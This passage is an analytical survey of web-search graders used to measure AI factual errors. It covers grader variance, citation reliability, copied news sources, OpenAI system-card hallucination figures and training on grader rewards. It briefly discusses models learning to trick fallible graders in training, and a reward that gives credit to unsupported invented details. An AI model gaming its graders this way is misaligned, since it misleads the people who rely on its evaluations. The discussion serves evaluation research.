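Small differences between search procedures can also arise because the grader gives different verdicts on identical requests. Pavlíček and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, and fixed the random seed to try to make the model's output repeatable. They then ran the single search twice. In the easy condition, the grader received the same request both times for all 293 claims and gave a different verdict on 20. In the hard condition, 292 requests were identical and 32 verdicts changed. Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6% between the two runs, a bigger change than most of the differences between search procedures.

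This explains almost all the apparent effects of the gate and the ledger in the easy condition. Relative to a single search, 22 verdicts switched between right and wrong. In 21 of these cases, the grader received the same request both times, so the extra searching could not have caused the change.

Stored results from earlier requests may have affected later ones. The server logs contain some evidence of this, but the researchers didn't establish it. When they kept one copy of the model loaded throughout, the variation almost disappeared and the gate gained 1 to 4 points over a single search. That gain is small compared with the 17 to 29 points lost with the full collections, and the gate more than doubled the number of model calls.

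### When the model has already answered wrongly

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala and colleagues tested whether good evidence is enough to correct a model's earlier mistake. They recorded a wrong closed-book answer from each model and put it back into the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as something the user believed. In the main experiment, they gave 709 questions to four models without search tools and varied the amount of evidence in the prompt.

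Even when the passages contained the right answer, models sometimes repeated the earlier mistake. Nemotron's accuracy was 73.2% without the mistake in the conversation, 57.2% when the mistake appeared as the model's own confident answer, and 40.3% when the user insisted on it and asked for confirmation. When the user insisted, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, but it abstained more often than it repeated the mistake. Qwen3.5 and Gemma lost at most 3.5 percentage points.

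A grader is in a similar position, because its prompt contains the answer it has to check. The experiment didn't test grading, but it suggests that a confidently worded wrong answer could sway some graders even when they have the evidence against it.

In the study's search experiment, putting a passage that settled the question in the prompt helped Qwen3.5 and Nemotron more than putting the right page at the top of the search results. Without help, a page containing the answer appeared in the results in 31 to 44% of attempts, and the models opened a source that settled the question in 8 to 32%. Compared with a passage that didn't contain the answer, the passage that settled the question raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Both groups received extra text, so the content of the passage made the difference.

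Nemotron's gain was smaller because it often kept searching instead of answering. In 19 of 51 attempts, it had the deciding passage from the start but searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. With the same passages and no search tool, it was right in 93 of 104 attempts, so the option to keep searching seems to have hurt this model's performance.

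### What a grader should record

Pavlíček and colleagues located these errors from records saved during the runs. Pagadala and colleagues recommend keeping a similar record for search systems inside companies. For a search-based grader, the two proposals come to roughly this:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Each query and its results, in order | Whether the search found the evidence |
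| The pages opened, and which version of each | Whether the model read what it found |
| The exact text given to the grader | Whether selection or summarising lost something |
| The grader's full reply, including its mark for each passage | Whether it misread the evidence or contradicted itself |
| The verdict before and after any rules | Whether the grader or a rule caused an abstention |
| The reason the run ended, and the number of model calls | Whether the grader abstained or ran out of steps, and at what cost |

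A system like SAGE would need to save both the snippets and the summaries, because a summary can omit a fact that appears in the snippets. It would also need a separate field for insufficient evidence, because its verdict is only "True" or "False".

A developer can't tell from these records that the search missed a page without knowing that the page exists, so the developer needs a sample of claims with known sources. The developer can then rerun each claim with the passage that settles it in the prompt, to see whether better retrieval would fix the error, and rerun the unchanged request to see how much the verdict varies by itself.

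The full reply also matters because the scoring program can be wrong. In a side experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, all 800 of a small model's answers were right, but the scoring program accepted only 154 of the 400 given normally and none of the 400 given when the conversation included a wrong answer. It had rejected every answer that ended with a source marker, even though the prompt had asked for one.

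The labels can be wrong too. Xie and colleagues reviewed 135 claims that their system had apparently misjudged. They found that 44 weren't proper claims, were too vague or subjective, or had doubtful labels, and another 15 concerned matters of debate. One claim, that choosing organic and local food in season can reduce transport emissions, was labeled "false".

Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 records of failed searches, averaging 73 messages each. Annotators marked the step where each search went wrong, its cause and a possible repair. The best existing method, using GPT-5.5, got all three right in 26.6% of cases. The researchers' own method, which compares three separate analyses of the same record before choosing a diagnosis, did so in 32.3%. Only one person annotated each case, so some disagreements between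 the methods and the annotators may reflect debatable labels. A SAGE check, with three searches and ten model calls, would leave a much shorter record.

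## Unreliable, unsupportive and mismatched sources

A grader can read a relevant page correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because the page is wrong. Errors also arise when a cited page doesn't contain the claim, or when it answers a slightly different question. Agreement between pages offers limited protection, since many copy one another.

### Replies that rest on unreliable pages

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how often chat assistants rely on unreliable sites. They gave four assistants 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics, and worded each claim six ways. Three of the wordings were written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim, and three as if by a user who believed it.

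The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 sites, and left out sites without a rating. They then used a Llama model to split the replies into statements and check whether the cited pages supported each one.

| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to unreliable sites | Statements supported by any cited page | Statements supported by credible pages | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
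|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 4% |

(The remaining citations went to sites in between, such as social media.)

Unreliable sites made up a small share of citations. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so roughly one in seven of its conversations included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited about six sources per conversation, and far fewer of its conversations included one.

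A reply can cite an unreliable site without relying on it, for example by linking to a propaganda outlet to show where a false story began. Unreliable pages supported at most 1.4% of any assistant's statements. But when Qwen Chat cited an unreliable source, such sources supported about 60% of the reply's statements.

A reply can be false even when its source supports every statement. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, give the example of a page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks. A search-based grader that reads only this page would accept a reply that repeats the page's claims and links to it.

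The assistants did worst on the war in Ukraine, where together they cited about 130 disinformation sources. About three quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. However, the researchers had chosen claims from Russian disinformation campaigns, so ordinary questions about the war would probably bring up fewer such sites.

GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its citations were to credible sites, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Thinking may have helped, but the questions that triggered it may also have had better sources available.

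### Citations that don't support the claim

A reliable page is no help if it doesn't contain the claim it is cited for. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange sites to ten models from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to check. GPT-4o mini graded each citation on three tests.

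| Test | Example of a failure | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page support the sentence that cites it? | The page contains nothing about the claim | 30.6% |
| Does this type of source suit the subject? | A personal blog on a medical question | 27.1% |
| Does the page's purpose fit the question? | A promotional page on a factual question | 5.1% |

Based on the published shares, about 53% of citations failed at least one test, and most of those failed only one. Checking only whether a source supports the claim would therefore miss many of the problems.

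The support test has five levels: supported, amplified (the sentence drops an important qualifier), contradicted, misattributed (the page is only loosely related) and fabricated (the page supports none of the sentence). Only the last two count as failures, so the 30.6% leaves out citations whose page contradicts the sentence, but there were few of these intermediate cases. The name "fabricated" is misleading, because a true sentence gets this label if the cited page doesn't contain it. On 200 citations, the grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators with a kappa of 0.86.

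On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a user who read only the answers would not have noticed how much their citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100% of their citations failed.

Models that chose more suitable sources didn't tend to cite them more faithfully. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% didn't support the claim they were cited for. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 30.1% were to unsuitable types and 12.3% didn't support the claim. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off, but models from the same company had similar results, so the pattern rests on little more than five independent cases.

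Some of the difference could also come from how the researchers extracted the text. They took two sentences around each citation mark for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, while Anthropic and Google return cited passages as separate blocks. A two-sentence extract can include a sentence that the citation wasn't meant to cover, which would make the first three companies look worse.

Video citations are harder to check than web pages because users can't skim an hour of speech. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 questions and collected 11,943 claims that each cited one YouTube video. Three graders compared every claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The researchers compared the graders' labels with those of two human annotators, who labelled separate samples of about 100 claims.

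| Grader | Claims without support, by subject area | Agreement with first annotator | Agreement with second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | 82.4% | 94.1% |

All three graders gave the same verdict on 87.7% of claims, but much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most claims had support. On the general-knowledge questions, they agreed on 85.0% of claims, while chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. Their chance-corrected agreement on these questions was about 0.47.

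People also disagreed about when to accept a claim. The two annotators gave the same label to 87.8% of the 49 claims they both judged. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, mostly because it was stricter about exaggeration. The samples that people judged contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected, so they provide little evidence about the many claims that only GPT-5.2 rejected. Those claims account for most of the difference between 4% and 19%.

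In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that about 40% of cases of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, come from a mutation passed down by a parent. The video attributes 40% to a faulty gene but adds that the fault can be inherited or acquired. All three graders rejected the claim, two as overstated and one as unverifiable. In *Verified Misguidance*, a sentence that drops a qualifier like this would probably count as "amplified" and pass. This is one reason the two studies' failure rates aren't directly comparable.

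The transcripts also omit whatever appears only on screen. When Gemini 3 Flash could watch the videos for a sample of 997 claims, about 125 claims, roughly a quarter of the unsupported ones, became supported. The rates in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Accurate evidence about a different question

A page can be reliable and fully support the claim it is cited for, yet answer a different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the official winner of Best Picture. The search returns an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and the model gives that film as the answer.

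To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave three models 100 questions from each of four collections. Each model answered each question three times with ordinary search results and three times with results that could also include pages answering a similar question with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 combinations of model and collection. The largest fall was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench collection. In 27.0% of those runs, the model gave the answer to the similar question.

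Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on xbench. In a sample of 100 runs for each model, the added pages appeared in the search results in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. Opening a page helped with the outdated claims that Walters and colleagues studied, but it doesn't help if the page is about something else. On another collection, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the added page as a clue rather than the answer.

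The added pages may not all have been accurate. Three annotators checked 40 of the alternative answers and confirmed 34 as correct for the similar question. None was correct for the original question, so the experiment still shows models giving answers that didn't fit the question.

Zhang and colleagues then told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. On 100 xbench questions, this reduced the share of runs that gave the answer to the similar question from 20.7% to 14.3%. But accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so most of the runs that avoided that answer apparently gave another wrong one.

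None of these experiments tested graders, but SAGE made the same mistake with the Royal Liverpool Hospital by relying on accurate pages about the wrong opening. A filter for unreliable sites would not have removed those pages.

### When several pages are one source

People often trust a claim more when several pages agree, which makes sense if the writers gathered their information separately. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a news site would publish it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One report raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Three independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1, or 98.5%. If the other two sites copied the first, they would have published the story whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 80%.

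Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share of articles with near-copies is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the articles' copies and the method can't detect thorough rewording.

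The researchers also showed four graders 80 false claims about invented people, so that the graders could not rely on memory. The table shows the share of false claims each grader accepted.

| Grader | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
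| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies strongly affected the two small models, and the note made no clear difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims on the basis of a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. With the note, Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including true ones, although without it Pro had accepted most claims on the basis of one report.

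In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places to separate the effect of repeating a statement from the effect of adding sources. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media. But when the same social media user's statement appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. When the statement appeared once with two users' names attached, they favoured the government's version again. The models apparently responded to the repetition and hardly at all to the number of sources.

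*Copies Are Not Confirmations* gives less clear evidence on this point. Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. That test had no conflicting source, so the effect of repetition may depend on the task.

*GraphEcho* (2026) defines two measures that would help a developer test this. If C(s, k) is a model's confidence when s separate sources reach it by k routes, then

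effect of repetition = C(1, k) − C(1, 1)

effect of independent sources = C(k, k) − C(1, k)

When all the sources support a claim, a grader that handles copies properly should have a repetition effect of zero and a positive effect for independent sources.

### Removing copies and weighting sources

One remedy is to remove copied reports before grading. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting true and false claims into real news articles and showing the grader only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell only from 51% to 49%. For Llama 3.2, the share of false claims accepted fell from 56% to 7%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 34% to 24%, because repetition had made the model more likely to accept those too. The reductions for copied claims are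 partly circular because the researchers used the same copy detector to find the groups of copies.

To catch reworded copies, they compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two reports:

novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later report

A report with a novelty below 0.4 counts as a copy and is withheld from the grader. For example, a report with ten such items, three of them new, has a novelty of 0.3. With this test, phi4 accepted 14% of the false claims that a language model had reworded, compared with 67% when it was given every report. The test wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports, but it caught only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

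Training can also reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to answer as it would have without the repeated text. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect by 78 to 79% in two comparisons. The instruction alone usually did not restore the models' original preferences. They tested only multiple-choice questions about invented facts, so the method may work less well on real search results.

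Another approach ranks reliable types of source higher. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its source type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.40 and rank below a government page with a similarity of 0.5, which would score 0.45.

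They tested this weighting on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places. Results for two questions got worse. This is weak evidence that weighting keeps out misinformation, especially as the misleading documents all carried labels with low weights. On the open web, someone would first have to work out what type of source each page is.

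Hwang and colleagues estimate each source's reliability from its agreement with the others. All sources start with equal weight, and a weighted vote picks the answer to each of a set of questions. If a source agrees with the chosen answers a share w of the time, and there are N sources, its new weight is

v = N × w − 1

and the process repeats until the weights settle. With four sources, one that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.6, and one that agrees 25% of the time gets zero. In tests with simulated sources of varying reliability, this beat both ordinary retrieval and an unweighted vote. But sites that copy one another also agree with one another, so on the real web the method could give them high weights for repeating the same mistake. Removing copies first would reduce this risk.

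Preferring primary documents, such as a court ruling or a company's own announcement, avoids some of these problems. Ten articles based on one press release then count as one document, and the grader doesn't depend on a journalist's summary. However, none of these studies measured whether preferring primary documents makes a grader's verdicts more accurate. In *Verified Misguidance*, GPT-5 drew 41.8% of its citations from official institutions but still often cited pages that didn't support its sentences. A primary source can also be out of date, like the article on PayPal's website that misled GPT-5.6 Luna.

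## Graders with web access in OpenAI's reports and in training

OpenAI uses graders with web access to estimate how often its models get facts wrong. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany its new models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two grading procedures, one for the kinds of prompts people send to ChatGPT and one for public test prompts.

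### Two ways of counting errors

In the first procedure, models with browsing turned on answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grader with web access then extracted the claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major factual errors. OpenAI's card shows the results in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
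|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. A model can lower its error rate by saying less, so the last column is a useful check. These figures imply about 0.3 wrong claims per answer for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3, with nearly the same number of correct claims.

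The second procedure uses prompts from LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI's o3 lists the claims in an answer that are relevant to the prompt, and a program groups them into batches of ten. Each batch goes to another instance of o3, together with the prompt and the full answer. This instance has a browser and may run up to three searches per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, and gives its reasons, links and extracts.

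SAFE's extraction step sometimes dropped a condition from a claim. Access to the full answer helps with this problem, and o3 is instructed not to count an error if the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the original answer. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts claims marked "unsure". If o3 marked 5 claims out of 100 false and 10 unsure, the error rate could be 5%, 5.6% or 15%, depending on whether the unsure claims are counted as correct, left out or counted as errors.

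### What browsing added at each size

The next table combines two more charts from OpenAI's card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. It shows the share of claims with an error, first without browsing and then with it. The mini and nano models are smaller versions of gpt-5-thinking, and o4-mini is a smaller reasoning model from o3's generation.

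| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

On biographies, browsing removed about 73% of the errors for all three sizes of GPT-5. The smallest model, nano, improved most in percentage points. Its error rate with browsing (2.1%) was lower than the full-size model's from memory (3.7%). Small Gopher models similarly beat a large one once they had search. The effect was stronger in the older pair, where o4-mini did far worse than o3 from memory but slightly better with browsing.

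Browsing made little difference on questions about concepts, where most error rates were already low, though o4-mini's rate went up. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because when browsing was off, OpenAI also told the grader to ignore statements about what information is available on the web, which the model had no way of checking.

The two procedures can rank models differently. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same error rate on ChatGPT prompts, but on LongFact questions about objects, answered without browsing, GPT-4o's rate was 1.1% and o3's was 7.9%. The prompts, the grader and the use of browsing all differ, so it's hard to tell which of them explains the discrepancy.

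Low rates on these prompts don't carry over to every kind of fact either. A *Nature* article, excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, reports that GPT-5 got 39% of scientific citations wrong in one test without internet access.

### What 75% agreement means

To check the grader used on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, and took this as a reason for confidence in the grader. The card doesn't include the number of claims, how OpenAI chose them, or how often each side was right. OpenAI reports no such check for the o3 procedure, the one whose instructions it published.

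That figure means little without the share of claims that people judged true. If that share was 90%, a grader that accepted every claim would have agreed with people 90% of the time. If people and the grader each rejected half of the claims, 75% would be a much better result, with a kappa of 0.5.

The published error rates offer a clue about the sample. Two raters disagree on a claim when only one of them rejects it, so to disagree on 25% of claims, the shares they reject must add up to at least 25%. On ChatGPT prompts, the grader rejected between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims. If the sample was similar, people must have rejected at least 12% of the claims, and more if they and the grader rejected any of the same ones.

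That is hard to reconcile with a grader that finds more errors than people do. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of claims the grader had rejected, or the raters used finer labels, such as "minor error" and "major error". If the sample did contain extra rejected claims, the 75% figure would be more impressive than it looks, but it wouldn't apply directly to ordinary answers.

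Like SAFE's developers, OpenAI re-examined only the cases where the grader and people disagreed, so it did not count mistakes they shared. Its finding is also about how many errors the grader caught, and a grader can catch more errors than people just by rejecting more claims, including true ones.

In the second procedure, o3 also grades its own answers. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. That tendency would favour o3, so it can't explain GPT-5's lead. Browsing presumably limits the tendency, since o3 rejected 24.2% of the claims in biographies it had written from memory.

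OpenAI trained GPT-5 to make fewer factual errors, and the card doesn't specify whether a grader similar to this one provided the training signal. If one did, GPT-5 may have become especially good at avoiding the errors that such graders notice, and this grader could favour it for that reason too. In the card's section on deception, OpenAI warns that models can learn to trick fallible graders during training.

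### Correcting an error rate for the grader's mistakes

If we know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true error rate from the measured one. Let e be the true share of claims that are wrong, s the share of wrong claims that the grader catches, and c the share of true claims that it passes. The grader rejects a share s of the wrong claims and a share 1 − c of the true ones, so the measured error rate is

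m = s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e)

Suppose a grader has s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, which would be good by the standards of most studies. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, the measured rate is 0.045 + 0.0475 = 9.25%, and more than half of the rejected claims are true. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, the measured rate is 0.009 + 0.0495 = 5.85%. The better model makes 80% fewer errors, but its measured rate is only 37% lower.

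The difference in percentage points suffers much less. For two models with the same s and c,

m₁ − m₂ = (s + c − 1) × (e₁ − e₂)

In the example, a true difference of 4 points shows up as 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 points.

Solving the first equation for e gives the correction:

e = (m − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

For the better model, (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, which is the true rate.

The correction can also give impossible results. With the same s and c, gpt-5-thinking's measured rate of 4.5% becomes (0.045 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about −0.6%. The assumed c must be wrong here, because a grader that rejects 5% of true claims would almost always produce a measured rate above 4.5%. OpenAI's grader must have passed roughly 95% or more of gpt-5-thinking's true claims. In the o3 procedure, several measured rates are below 1%, so o3 can have wrongly rejected at most about one in 100 true claims in those tests.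 But low rates don't show how many errors a grader misses, since a grader that accepts every claim would produce a rate of zero.

The formula also fails when s + c is 1. The grader is then as likely to reject a true claim as a false one, so the measured rate is the same whatever the true rate is. When s + c is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any error in m, s or c. Even with a good grader, a small error in c matters when few claims are false. If the measured rate is 5.85% and c is 0.96 rather than 0.95, the true rate is about 2.2%, more than double the earlier estimate.

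To estimate s and c, people have to label a random sample of claims, including ones the grader accepted. When models are accurate, this sample has to be large. If 1% of claims are wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten errors, too few to distinguish a grader that catches 90% of them from one that catches 70%.

The comparison between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is more reliable than either rate alone. If s = 0.90 and c = 0.98 for both models, the true rates are 2.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.2% for o3, a reduction of 77%. OpenAI reported a smaller reduction, 65%, because wrongly rejected true claims inflate the lower rate proportionally more.

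However, a grader may catch fewer of a stronger model's errors, perhaps because they are more plausible. If it caught only 40% of gpt-5-thinking's errors, that model's true error rate would be 6.6%, a 46% reduction compared with o3. o3 would be the more accurate model only if the grader caught fewer than about 23% of gpt-5-thinking's errors, which seems unlikely.

### From ordinary conversations to flagged ones

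In December 2025, OpenAI was still using a grader with web access on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including tax, law and news. The rate for gpt-5-thinking in August had been 4.5%, yet OpenAI describes the newer model as only on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Although the five areas cover only part of the traffic, the gap suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts or the grader between the two reports, so rates from different cards don't reliably show a trend.

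By April 2026, OpenAI had switched to conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI writes that the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because they made more claims. (Taken literally, the first figure means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may have meant that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%.)

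Longer answers can cancel the benefit of a lower error rate per claim. For example, if 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate per claim falls by 23%, to 3.85%, but the answer grows to 13 claims, the chance is still about 40%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use the same kind of flagged conversations. Both measure how often an answer contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than Sol, with the clearest improvement at low reasoning settings.

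The sections on factual errors in these two cards don't describe the grader or mention web access. OpenAI may well still use a search-based grader, but readers can't tell from these sections whether it does or how accurate the grader is.

Flagged conversations make a harder test, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. They also favour new models on the second measure, because OpenAI chose them for mistakes an earlier model had made. A new model that was equally unreliable but made different mistakes would repeat fewer of the flagged ones. Users also flag only the errors they notice, which leaves out many of the plausible ones. The second measure should be easier to grade, though, because the grader only has to look for one known error.

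### Astra's changing error rate

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a blog post that included results from an "internal hallucination benchmark". In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post.

| Version of the post | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. (New York time) | 4.2% | 12.2% |
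| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI had taken the post down and republished it in between. It said it couldn't disclose the reasons, but that they had nothing to do with the test results. Other figures also changed, including some for Anthropic's models, and not all the changes favoured Astra.

A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run, and that OpenAI had corrected the figures so that they would be its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also considered late changes normal, but he wanted companies to report what had changed when they revise a score.

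A change of a few points matters little for a score of 60%, but it can double or halve a score of 4%. Chance alone could explain Astra's change if the test was small. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't include the number of test items. The margin of error around 4.2% would be about 2.3 points either way with 300 items and 0.7 with 3,000. But both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later returned to exactly their original values. That looks more like a switch between two versions of the test or two sets of runs than random variation.

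The benchmark may measure how often models misdescribe their own capabilities, not factual errors about the world. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the benchmark under "Alignment" and describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make such misdescriptions. The published rates of 4.2% and 12.2% differ by almost exactly that factor. If they come from that test, the difference between them is not evidence about OpenAI's search-based graders, and the 4.2% is not comparable with gpt-5-thinking's 4.5%.

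### Training a model on the grader's verdicts

A developer can also use a search-based grader to provide rewards in training. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, to write answers that web pages don't contradict.

They started with prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models and kept those that called for checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google using an existing answer and stored up to ten pages. During training, the model writes eight answers to a prompt. A program picks the eight stored passages that best match each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them. The reward is

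r = 1 if the grader finds no contradiction

r = 0 if it finds one

The paper's abstract describes the reward as 1 only for an entirely correct answer, but the actual rule also gives 1 to "I don't know" and does not penalize invented details that none of the passages mention.

The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the other seven:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

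If two of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two passing answers get an advantage of about +1.7, and training makes answers like them more likely. The other six get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the grades provide no training signal for that prompt. A separate penalty, with an adjustable weight, discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour.

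For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models with two graded rewards: VeriScore, which is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and a language model's rating of the answer's quality from 0 to 10. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show the share of wrong claims in long answers, and the next two show the share of wrong short answers. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval uses another model to compare answers with those of a standard competitor, and the score is the adjusted share of comparisons won.

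| Reward | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| Quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% |

Rewarding general quality increased the share of wrong claims in long answers. VeriScore and the binary reward both reduced it substantially. They were nearly tied on WildHallucinations, which covers many kinds of real people, places and things. The binary reward's clearest advantages were fewer wrong short answers and better scores on AlpacaEval.

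Most of the improvement on short answers came from the model learning when to decline. Out of 100 PopQA questions, the original model got about 20 right and 71 wrong, and declined to answer 8. After training with the binary reward, it got 18 right and 27 wrong, and declined 55. It gave two fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones, which is better for most purposes. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost the same before training (20.2%) and after (20.6%), so the model knew no more than before.

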